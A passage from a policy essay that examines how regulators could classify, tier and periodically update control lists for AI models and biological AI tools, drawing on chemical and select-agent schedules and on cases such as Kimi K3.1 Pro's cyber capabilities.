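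### A shared limit based on perplexity

AI companies could also agree on a shared limit on model capability, which a company could exceed only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. They would need a measure of capability they could all apply, and perplexity is one candidate.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the tokens that actually follow probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, …, p<sub>n</sub>, then

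perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/n</sup>

If a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity, and models would need further safeguards to go below it.

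Perplexity has some advantages over the tests that OpenAI has had to retire. It is continuous, so it doesn't suddenly reach 100%, and nobody has to judge whether an answer is good. It also tracks ability more closely than training compute does, because a more efficient training method lowers perplexity even if compute stays the same.

But companies could get around the perplexity limit, because predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, for example, can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could stop just short of the limit and then improve the model with reinforcement learning, much as Nvidia did with its chips under the export rules.

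Companies would also have to agree on a unit of text for measuring perplexity. If one model divides a passage into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 16, another that divides it into 200 tokens and predicts the whole passage equally well has a perplexity of 4. Measuring uncertainty per character would remove this discrepancy, but the companies would still need a shared set of texts that were not in any model's training data. Even a comparable figure would measure general ability, so it would not show whether a model had learned dangerous biology or its developer had removed that material from the training data.

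## What would listing criteria for AI models and capabilities look like?

Perplexity would rank models by general ability, whereas officials who classify chemicals and pathogens look for particular dangers. They consider how much harm an item can do, who needs it for peaceful work, how easily people could get it and whether anyone has used it as a weapon. Each of these criteria has a counterpart for AI models:

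| Older criterion | Counterpart for AI | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The scale of harm a model newly puts within reach of a stated kind of actor | Trials that compare people with and without the model |
| Lack of legitimate use | The benefit people would lose under a restriction, less what a safer model could supply | Work that users can't do with the safer model |
| Proliferation risk | Availability of the weights, cost of reproducing the model, and whether anyone could recall it | Release terms, training costs, copies in circulation |
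| Past use as a weapon | Documented misuse | Confirmed incidents in which the model made a difference |

### Harm within reach

Chemists can measure a poison's lethal dose without knowing who might use it, but an AI model does much of its harm by helping someone, so regulators have to specify whom. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of actor. Someone working alone mainly gains information and help with problems, but still lacks laboratory skills. An organised group can pool its members' skills and get more out of the same information. A state laboratory can already do much of what a model offers, but its staff and equipment are so good that even a small improvement may matter. The paper recommends that researchers report uplift, the added capability a model provides, separately for each group.

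Some scoring tools already take the actor into account. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, describes a tool from the research organisation RAND that combines an actor's capacity with the kind of change the actor might make to a pathogen.

The most direct evidence comes from trials in which only some participants may use the model, and so far the results depend heavily on the task. In a randomised trial of 153 people that Chan and colleagues describe, AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks, although those with AI made modestly more progress on the intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. A regulator who relied on the computer-based tasks might overestimate what novices could do in a laboratory. But the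 models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

Regulators would also have to estimate how much harm a given uplift would cause. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this with a six-part model, which starts with the number of people who have the means and intent to attack and ends with the number who might die. In a simpler version, if five groups attempt an attack each year, each has a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people on average, the expected toll is 5 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 500 deaths a year. A model that raised the chance of success to 1.5% would add 250 expected deaths a year. All three inputs are very uncertain, but writing them down lets critics see which one they dispute.

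Steph Guerra of RAND said in August 2026 that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). If so, the top tier of a list of biological capabilities might be nearly empty at first. Regulators could still define that tier in advance, as the EU's Code of Practice already requires companies to do.

### The benefit lost

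A general-purpose model has so many peaceful uses that it would never meet a criterion of "little or no use." Regulators could instead ask what people would lose if they had to switch to the best permitted substitute. If a safer model can do nine-tenths of the work, restricting the original would take away only the remaining tenth.

Some developers already offer substitutes of this kind. Carter and Butchello (2026) report in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that EvolutionaryScale provides its protein model ESM3 through its own computers but openly releases a smaller version for academic research. Their paper comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats.

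A substitute can also be much less useful than what it replaces. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Fable 5, a leading public model, passed requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. This hurt the people with the best reasons to ask such questions, while most other users would hardly have noticed.

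The loss is difficult to measure. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out that AI's benefits are often spread thinly and hard to predict, and that nobody has a good way to compare economic growth with lives lost in an attack. They suggest concentrating on harm until the measurements improve. The chemical schedules use the scale of commercial production as a rough measure. The number of users might serve the same purpose for AI, but it would overstate the loss by including people who could easily switch to a safer model.

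### How far a model can spread

Proliferation risk depends first on who has a model's weights, because a developer can't recall them after releasing them openly, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses. Unlike a factory's stock of phosgene, a downloaded model doesn't get used up, and copying it costs almost nothing.

Keeping a model's weights private does not always prevent others from gaining its capabilities. Carter and Butchello explain that a skilled user with the code, the training data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model. If the code and data are public, withholding the weights therefore limits access only while training remains expensive. Many biological tools need only modest computing power, according to Zakaria's 2026 RAND Europe presentation, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*.

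A regulator could grade models by how much a new user would have to spend to get the dangerous ability. For open-weight models, that includes the cost of removing the safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of an open model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200 of computing. By contrast, reproducing a closed frontier model might cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

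### Documented misuse

The chemical guidelines count developing or stockpiling a weapon as well as using one, so a confirmed attempt to misuse a model should count even if it failed. The evidence would have to show that the model made a difference to the attempt. If a fraudster used a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email, the incident proves little about the model.

Misuse records are more informative in cybersecurity than in biology. Caputo and colleagues expect attackers to use AI against easy targets before hard ones, and many organisations already report attacks. Small incidents can therefore serve as "practical evaluations" that give warning of larger ones. In biology, the first serious incident might be the catastrophe the list was meant to prevent.

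Records of misuse will also be uneven, because a developer can look for misuse of a model it runs on its own computers, but nobody monitors what people do with downloaded weights. Counting incidents would make closed models look worse than open ones, and the companies that searched hardest would have the worst records. Documented misuse is therefore a good reason to move a model to a stricter tier, but a clean record is a poor reason to relax controls, since misuse may have gone undetected.

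### What should the list name?

These criteria could apply to several kinds of entry:

| Entry on the list | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A named model | Anyone can look it up | Modified copies and new models are not covered |
| A capability | Covers every model that has it | Somebody has to test each model |
| A specialised tool | Reaches narrow tools that compute thresholds miss | A harmless tool may become dangerous when joined to another |
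| A form of access | Keeps the model available for legitimate use | Stops working once the weights are public |
| Training data | Acts before anyone trains a model | Models may learn the same ability from other data |

A list of named models would look most like the existing lists, and one model has already been controlled individually. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions export controls, since ended, on an earlier model, Mythos 5. But a model's name can be ambiguous. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. If an entry for Mythos 5 covered the weights, it would also cover Fable 5, the public product. If it covered only the Mythos 5 product, it would miss a stolen copy of Fable 5 with the safeguards removed, which would be much the same thing.

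A capability entry avoids this problem because it covers a model whatever its name. It resembles a family definition in a chemical schedule, except that a regulator has to test the model, and may get an inconclusive result, instead of comparing a molecule with a drawn structure. AI companies define their own thresholds by capability, and the Oxford Martin memo proposes a version that all of them could share.

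### Tiers by expected harm

Caputo and colleagues would sort models by how likely they are to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. They suggest four tiers: "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". In their illustration, an 85% chance of fairly minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious harm might both be unacceptable. They argue that governments and the public should choose the actual numbers, rather than AI companies.

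For many risks, nobody can estimate such numbers well, so the memo has two fallbacks. If the margin of error is too large, risk managers would write representative scenarios. A model that could bring about a whole scenario would go in the top tier, and one that could cause part of it would go in a lower tier. If scenarios are also unworkable, managers would assign tiers by capability alone. At every stage, they would add a safety buffer so that a borderline model goes into the stricter tier. The buffer would be wider where measurements are less accurate, and also in the higher tiers.

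The memo's numerical tiers have a clear advantage over the scores for pathogens, because a probability of harm has a meaning that a rank lacks. But the fallbacks would make risks harder to compare. One model might be "dangerous" because it has a 3% chance of causing a certain amount of damage, and another because it could carry out half of a scenario. Nobody could tell whether the two were equally dangerous. Loss of control over an AI system, which the memo describes as especially hard to quantify, would probably have some of the least comparable tiers.

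Under the memo's proposal, safeguards could also lower a model's tier. A company could choose any combination of measures that reduced the expected harm enough, or regulators could require particular ones, such as protection against theft. The EU, by contrast, classifies a model by what it could do without safeguards. The memo's approach gives companies a reason to invent cheaper protections, but it succeeds only if the protections work. Caputo and colleagues accept that a very capable model may belong in the unacceptable tier despite its safeguards if attackers can remove them.

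### A list of specialised tools

Compute thresholds are a poor way to find dangerous biological tools. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* explains that it is unclear how well compute predicts what these tools can do, and that many research groups in different countries make them. A list of tools could include one that a university trained in a week.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tested a method for choosing the entries. According to Zakaria, the team divided the field into eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and found 1,131 tools. It scored 57 of the most advanced on their misuse-relevant capabilities and on their maturity and availability, and then combined the scores. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as Red (high concern) and 15 as Amber (needing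 individual follow-up). The other 29 needed no immediate action.

The results suggest that developers don't restrict tools according to their danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that 61.5% of the high-concern tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source. Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. With only 57 tools, the index could have missed a weak relationship, but it would probably have shown a strong tendency to restrict the most dangerous tools.

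The index is not yet a control list, because it doesn't publicly name the tools it scored. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as a deliberate choice to avoid giving attackers a guide. But developers can't comply with duties unless they know their tool is listed. A regulator could notify the developer privately, which would work for a hosted tool with one owner but not for a tool that thousands of people have already downloaded, since all of them would need to know.

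A combined score could also be the same for a very capable tool that its developer keeps private and a less capable one that anybody can download. The first needs protection against theft, which would be pointless for the second. Publishing the separate scores would let officials match the duties to each tool's risks.

### Tiers of access

Regulators could also classify the terms of access to a model. Carter and Butchello propose four risk levels for biological tools, with stricter checks on people who receive the full model than on people who use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests to the model while it stays on the developer's computers.

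| Tool's risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Such users, if they have a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Such users, if a specific project requires it | Such users, if they have a reason to need it |

For tools above the lowest level, hosting has the same effect on access as moving the tool down one level, because the host can watch for unusual requests, keep the safeguards in place and cut off a user. The lightest check confirms the user's email address and affiliation. At the next level, the developer would verify the user's identity and connection to science. The strictest check includes evidence of the project, such as a grant.

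The weak point is deciding who counts as "legitimate". Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that such checks favour researchers at rich, well-known institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, especially in developing countries. Their paper proposes flexible criteria and more hosted access, which also helps researchers who lack the computers to run a model themselves. That works well for people who only want to use a tool, but is less helpful to those who need the weights to study or rebuild it. The proposal would also take time to put into practice, since only 3% of the 375 biological tools in a survey cited by the International AI Safety Report had any safeguards.

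Toh and Jain propose three tiers for AI in general. "AI for Learning" would be open to everyone, including anonymous users, and could have open weights. "AI for Exploration" would serve researchers and businesses, with identity checks and monitoring that increase with capability. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" would be available only to vetted organisations, with full records of use and no public weights. Independent public bodies would assign the tiers.

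They score a system on four axes: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure or misuse in its field (D), and its purpose and demonstrated safety (S). Each axis indicates a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one decides:

T = max(T<sub>C</sub>, T<sub>A</sub>, T<sub>D</sub>, T<sub>S</sub>)

Under the highest-axis rule, a system goes in the highest tier it reaches on any axis. A system rated 1, 1, 3 and 1 therefore goes in Tier 3, although its average is 1.5. Additive scoring or a knock-out rule could have put it lower. The highest-axis rule is cautious, but adding more axes can only raise a system's tier or leave it unchanged.

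A model's purpose can't lower its tier in this scheme, so a frontier model offered for teaching is still Tier 3. Toh and Jain reason that students rarely need the most capable model, since a small one provides most of the educational value. They don't test this claim, and it is more plausible for students in an introductory course than for doctoral students in biology.

### Levels for training data

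Data controls would act at an earlier stage. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data, according to what a model might learn from it:

| Level | What a model might learn | Control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most biology | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
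| 2 | Certain traits of viruses that might cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users |
| 3 | Dangerous traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Traits that make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural ones | Screening in advance, in a secure computing environment |

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed this approach. Some experimental evidence supports it. ESM3 and Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left viral data out of training. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling a small amount of data could make it safer to publish models openly, because outsiders would lack the data needed to restore a dangerous ability.

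The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points out that nobody can identify in advance which data points to remove to prevent dangerous predictions while preserving closely related useful ones, so developers would have to leave out large amounts of data. The proposed levels partly avoid this by letting approved researchers train on the restricted data, but they still rest on the assumption that a model needs data close to the ability in question. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will grow, and that the levels would need revising if models could generalise widely from such data.

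A blog post from the University of Virginia, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), examines how the proposal would have worked early in the pandemic, when much of the urgent research might have fallen into restricted levels. The proposal would lift restrictions for a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, which answers most of the concern if officials act quickly. But in the first weeks of an outbreak, they may not know whether it is significant, and shared data could help them find out.

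### Four invented models

An example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose regulators score four models from 0 to 10 on three measures of hazard, where 10 is the greatest concern. Scores for harm and spread count double. Under the additive rule, a model enters the upper tier if it gets at least 25 of the 50 possible points. Under the knock-out rule, it must score at least 3 on every measure.

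| Invented model | Harm within reach (×2) | Spread (×2) | Documented misuse (×1) | Total | Additive rule | Knock-out rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model | 9 | 2 | 5 | 27 | Upper | Lower |
| Open-weight general model | 5 | 9 | 6 | 34 | Upper | Upper |
| Narrow biological tool | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | Upper | Lower |
| Small coding model | 1 | 10 | 6 | 28 | Upper | Lower |

The rules give the same result only for the open-weight general model. The additive rule puts the small coding model in the upper tier because it is widespread and petty criminals often use it, although it can do little damage. Moving the cut-off wouldn't fix this, because any cut-off low enough to include the frontier model, which scores 27, also includes the coding model, which scores 28.

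The knock-out rule keeps the coding model off the list, but it also leaves off two systems that belong there, which is worse. It excludes the biological tool because nobody has misused it yet, so regulators could not list it until after an attack. It also excludes the frontier model because its developer guards the weights, although a single theft could put them in other hands.

A mixed rule does better. If a model must score at least 5 for harm and at least 25 in total, the coding model drops out and the other three stay in. Misuse can still raise a model's total, but no model needs a history of misuse to qualify. Real scores might produce fewer disagreements than these invented ones, as they did for pathogens.

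Regulators also score legitimate use from 0 to 10 and subtract it from the hazard score. The legitimate-use score measures the benefit that a restriction would eliminate, after allowing for safer substitutes. For example, two biological tools might each have a hazard score of 32. Vaccine laboratories depend on the first, and nothing else does its job, so it loses 9 points and falls to the lower tier with 23. The second is just as widely used, but a safer tool can do nearly all the same work, so it loses 1 point and stays in the upper tier with 31.

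Phosgene is in a mild schedule for a similar reason, but subtracting the benefit score can put an AI model in too low a tier. The closed frontier model, the most capable of the four, might well have a benefit score of 10, which would reduce its total from 27 to 17 and put it in the lower tier. If its developer then published the weights, its spread score would rise from 2 to 10 and its total to 33, enough for the upper tier. The classification would have little effect by then, because nobody could recall the copies.

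A useful model could therefore go in a milder tier only if that tier still restricted the release of its weights. For a hosted model, this tier could work much like phosgene's, with records of use in place of records of production. It would do little to control a tool that anyone can already download.

### Are a model's properties stable enough to list?

A sarin molecule has the same structure everywhere, but a model's abilities depend on its setting. This is partly why Ziosi and colleagues consider methods for predicting misuse immature. Chan and colleagues note that a model can even give help it would otherwise refuse when it is connected to software that lets it plan and use other programs.

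The comparison between AI models and scheduled chemicals is imperfect because better software can make a model more dangerous but doesn't change the toxicity of sarin. Regulators could respond by testing each model in the most capable setup that a determined user could plausibly assemble, though the model's listing would be valid only for the tools that existed at the time of the test. The harm a pathogen does also varies, depending on immunity and medical care, yet officials still classify pathogens.

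Safeguards create a similar problem, because two copies of one model may behave very differently. As a partial solution, regulators could adapt the select-agent exclusion for weakened strains. They could exempt a model whose dangerous abilities the developer has removed, and withdraw the exemption from any copy in which someone restores them. This would be much harder to enforce than the rule for strains, which only certain laboratories can handle. Toh and Jain point out that safety tests of an original model show little about its modified copies, and that nobody has to test the copies before people use them.

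Listing criteria for AI models would also need to take account of defences, as the criteria for select agents already do with vaccines and treatments. The ability to exploit a software flaw, for example, is much less useful once everyone has installed the repair. The listed model may also improve the defences itself, which is a less familiar problem for a control list. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to cybersecurity defenders first for this reason, and a strict tier that kept it from them could have left more flaws open to attack. This is a strong argument for controlling access by user, but a weaker one for publishing the weights, because attackers would get the model at the same time.

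Combining models and tools can also create danger. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, focuses on AI agents that use biological tools and notes that many of these tools are benign or defensive. Zakaria similarly warns that fixed categories miss risks where technologies meet. Regulators could not list every combination, since pairing each of the 1,131 tools in the RAND Europe survey with each of 20 general-purpose models would give 22,620 pairs. They could instead write one entry for any system that achieves a stated dangerous result, however its parts are arranged. Such an entry would work like the general purpose criterion and share its drawback, because a developer might not know that someone had built a covered system from its tool.

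Critics can also object that a list would hold back careful developers while others published similar models anyway. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak and that developers in some countries will ignore the rules, but argue that tiers would still make dangerous models rarer and more expensive to get. Their argument is convincing for models that are very expensive to train, because few organisations could replace a withheld one, but it is much weaker for biological tools. The 57 tools in the RAND Europe index came from 24 countries, and a small laboratory in any of them might be able to build the next one.

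## How could a tiered AI list be kept up to date?

Officials would have to revise a list of AI models far more often than states revise the chemical schedules, because a small laboratory may soon be able to build what only a leading company can build today. How the list goes out of date depends on whether the lines between its tiers are absolute or frontier-relative. An absolute line stays at one level of ability or training compute, while a frontier-relative line moves with the best current models.

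### Two kinds of line

A threshold set at a fixed amount of training compute covers more models every year. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, as they did until 2024, the largest run in three years will use 64 to 125 times as much compute as today's largest. Many routine models would then exceed a threshold set at today's largest run, just as ordinary computers outgrew the old export limits.

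A line set relative to the frontier avoids this build-up. Brundage and colleagues use one in their proposal for auditing AI companies. They count a model as frontier AI if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best. But a dangerous model leaves the category once others are far enough ahead, even though it can still do everything it could before.

The number of models covered also depends on the pace of progress. If the best score on a test rises from 50 to 80 in a year, the category includes every model above 50. If it rises only from 78 to 80, a model needs at least 78 to be included. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that a threshold based on general performance misses narrow systems with one dangerous ability. They suggest using several thresholds together and want any legal threshold to be open to change.

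One law could use both kinds of line, because they suit different duties. A frontier-relative line fits testing and incident reporting, which matter most for the newest models because nobody yet knows what they can do. An absolute line makes more sense for duties to guard the weights or check users, because these are meant to prevent a particular harm, which doesn't shrink when rival models improve. Officials should move the absolute line when defences change.

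### Three years of falling prices

Dangerous abilities also become affordable to more people. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

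If costs fall 13-fold a year, they fall about 2,200-fold over three years, so a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $4.55. But costs fall more slowly as a level of performance ages, from about 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Even if the decline slowed no further, a level that is already two years old would become only about 100 times cheaper over the next three years, and the $10,000 task would cost about $96.

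Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found prices falling 3.23-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 24.5-fold a year on another. Over three years, these rates would compound to about 34-fold and nearly 15,000-fold. Officials can therefore be confident that prices will fall a lot, but they can't be sure how far for any particular dangerous task.

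These figures all concern the price of running models, not training them. The compute needed to train a model to a given level falls more slowly. If better methods halve it every nine months, it falls 16-fold in three years. Officials therefore can't use the 13-fold estimate to set a training-compute threshold, but the falling price of running models does affect who can use a dangerous ability. A task that needs $10,000 of computing today may be affordable for an organised group now and for almost anyone in three years.

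Much of the saving comes from new models, as it did between o3 and Luna, and a list of named models would not cover them.

### The open-weight lag as a deadline

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how far the best open-weight models trail closed ones at offensive cyber tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* put the lag in general performance at a year or less, even for open models that run on a consumer graphics chip.

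The lag between closed and downloadable models is roughly the time officials have to prepare. When a dangerous cyber ability appears in a closed model, they can expect it to appear about half a year later in weights that anyone can download. If they reviewed the list only every two years, as American law requires for select agents, three to six such lags would pass between reviews.

### Who may move a threshold

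The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold for systemic risk and add benchmarks and indicators as technology develops. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons for such changes. The Commission has not yet changed the threshold from the Act's original 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

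California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend any changes, but only the legislature can make them. The law's 10<sup>26</sup> threshold has not changed.

Under the vetoed SB 1047, a state agency would have set the compute thresholds from 2027, including the one for models made by fine-tuning a covered model. If the agency did nothing, the bill's own figures would have stayed in force. This would have prevented a gap in the law but also allowed outdated thresholds to remain. The agency could not have changed the requirement that training cost more than $100 million.

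*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a trade-off between putting the definition in a statute and leaving it to an agency. An agency can usually update a definition faster than a legislature can, and often knows more about the subject. A statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. American courts have also become less willing to defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws. A legislature could therefore set a starting threshold and explicitly give an agency power to revise it.

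An executive order is even easier to issue, but also easier to undo. President Biden's 2023 order required the Commerce Department to update its technical criteria regularly, but President Trump revoked the order 15 months later.

### Five tools for upkeep

The older lists suggest five tools, which could work for AI as follows:

| Tool | Who could decide | Evidence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | A regulator, within limits set by the legislature | Tests of leading open and closed models, prices, incidents | Every six months |
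| Emergency listing | A minister, subject to appeal | Early tests by a government institute | About a week |
| Family rule | The developer, with disputes going to the regulator | Shared weights, training records | On release |
| Catch-all rule | A regulator or court | Purpose, effects, the developer's own tests | Applies at once, enforced later |
| De-tiering | The regulator, at a developer's request | Independent tests, including attempts to restore lost abilities | A fixed deadline, such as 90 days |

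The interval between **scheduled reviews** would need to be about as long as the open-weight lag. A legal deadline doesn't guarantee that reviews happen on time, since American officials took almost five years over a select-agent review that was due within two. For audits, Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger incentive than a deadline. An auditor would record the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer held. A regulator could attach similar conditions to a model's tier, such as "no open-weight model has this ability". A new release that broke the condition could then trigger a review before the next scheduled one.

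Emergency listing depends on how quickly officials can get evidence. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published test results on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

A week was enough to gather useful evidence about Kimi K3, but not to reach a clear answer. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 was far behind the leading American models. On 41 tasks that asked a model to exploit known software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and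 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows only what K3 could do to a weakly protected company.

An emergency list with a frontier-relative threshold would have left out K3 if it covered only models level with the leaders. It would probably have included K3 if it covered models up to a year behind the leaders, because open-weight models trailed by only four to seven months on cyber tasks. An absolute threshold of "can complete this attack unaided" might also have included it.

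An expiry date makes officials evaluate a model properly instead of leaving a hurried decision in place, but the order has to last long enough for them to finish. Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026. A provisional order issued that day under the proposed FRONTIER Act could have lasted until 7 December, and AISI published its findings the next day. AISI wasn't working to that deadline and might have finished sooner if it had been. But if an order delaying the release of the weights expires too early, people can copy them, and no later order can bring the copies back.

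American officials could not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing the weights. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that in October China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. The effect on open models would depend partly on whether publishing weights online counts as an export.

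### Fine-tuned and distilled descendants

**A family rule** for AI would extend a model's tier to models made from it. Developers make such models mainly by fine-tuning, which changes an existing model's weights through further training, or by distillation, in which a new model learns from an older model's answers.

Both are common. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training. According to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), the American company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2, and Thinking Machines used an earlier Kimi model to generate some training data for its model Inkling.

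Officials can often recognise a fine-tuned copy by comparing its weights with the original's. They can reasonably presume that the copy has the same dangerous abilities and put it in the same tier unless its developer shows otherwise. The EU's rule, based on whether a modification used more than a third of the original compute, is for deciding who is responsible for the model, not which tier it belongs in. It could also miss gradual change. If two firms in turn each add 30% of the original compute, neither crosses the threshold, although together they have added 60%.

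Distilled models are harder to trace because they needn't share weights with the original. Officials would need training records or logs of the questions the new model's developer sent to the original. A distilled model may also lack the original's dangerous abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an American allegation that K3 was distilled from Anthropic's Fable, and suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak results on cyberattacks. This is plausible, since a model can't learn much about hacking from answers that don't cover it.

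A rule that covered every model distilled from a listed one would include many harmless models, such as a small one that learned French grammar from a powerful model's answers. Officials could instead presume that a model is covered only if it learned from the original's answers in the dangerous field, and test the rest only if they had other reasons for concern.

**A catch-all rule** would cover models that the named entries and the family rule both miss. Biden's order contained one possible wording. Its definition, based on dangerous abilities, included models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" them and models whose safeguards blocked the dangerous use.

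This wording would cover a developer who removes an ability so superficially that others can quickly restore it. But the developer would have to guess how much effort counts as "easily", and a court might settle the question only after the weights are public. A catch-all rule is therefore more useful for punishing reckless releases than for helping careful companies work out in advance what they may publish.

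### Conditions for moving a model down

Regulators would need to state the conditions for moving a model to a lower tier, which the select-agent rules don't do for Tier 1 agents. A model might qualify if new tests showed that its dangerous ability was weaker than officials had thought, or if better defences made that ability less harmful.

It is harder to decide whether officials should also relax controls when competitors offer the same ability. The argument from marginal risk supports doing so. But with a lag of four to seven months, this rule would release most closed models from user checks within a year, and the least cautious developer would in effect set the tier for everyone.

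Regulators could reduce this problem by deciding separately whether to lift each duty. When an open model has the same dangerous ability as a closed one, they have a good reason to drop some user checks on the closed model. They still have reason to require reports of serious incidents, which show how people misuse the ability. The open model also doesn't justify publishing the closed model's weights if the closed model has other dangerous abilities that no open model has.

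### Does a trimmed model deserve a lower tier?

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful test of de-tiering because Moonshot tried to make the model less dangerous and measured the result. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's account, in which the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws with more training. Moonshot attributed this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

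Moonshot then gave the model real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each task. It ran the same test on a version trained without the cuts. The figures come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
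| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the new training had added to K3's score, or about a sixth. The released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3.

A tier boundary at 85% would separate the released model from the unfiltered one. It would also put DeepSeek's model in the stricter tier because of a lead of less than five points on a test that Moonshot designed and ran itself. A boundary anywhere from 34% to 81% would keep both versions of K3.1 Pro in the stricter tier and K3 below it. The scores give little reason to put the released model in the same tier as K3.

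AISI's test supports the same conclusion. The released K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's June 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5, on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, although neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

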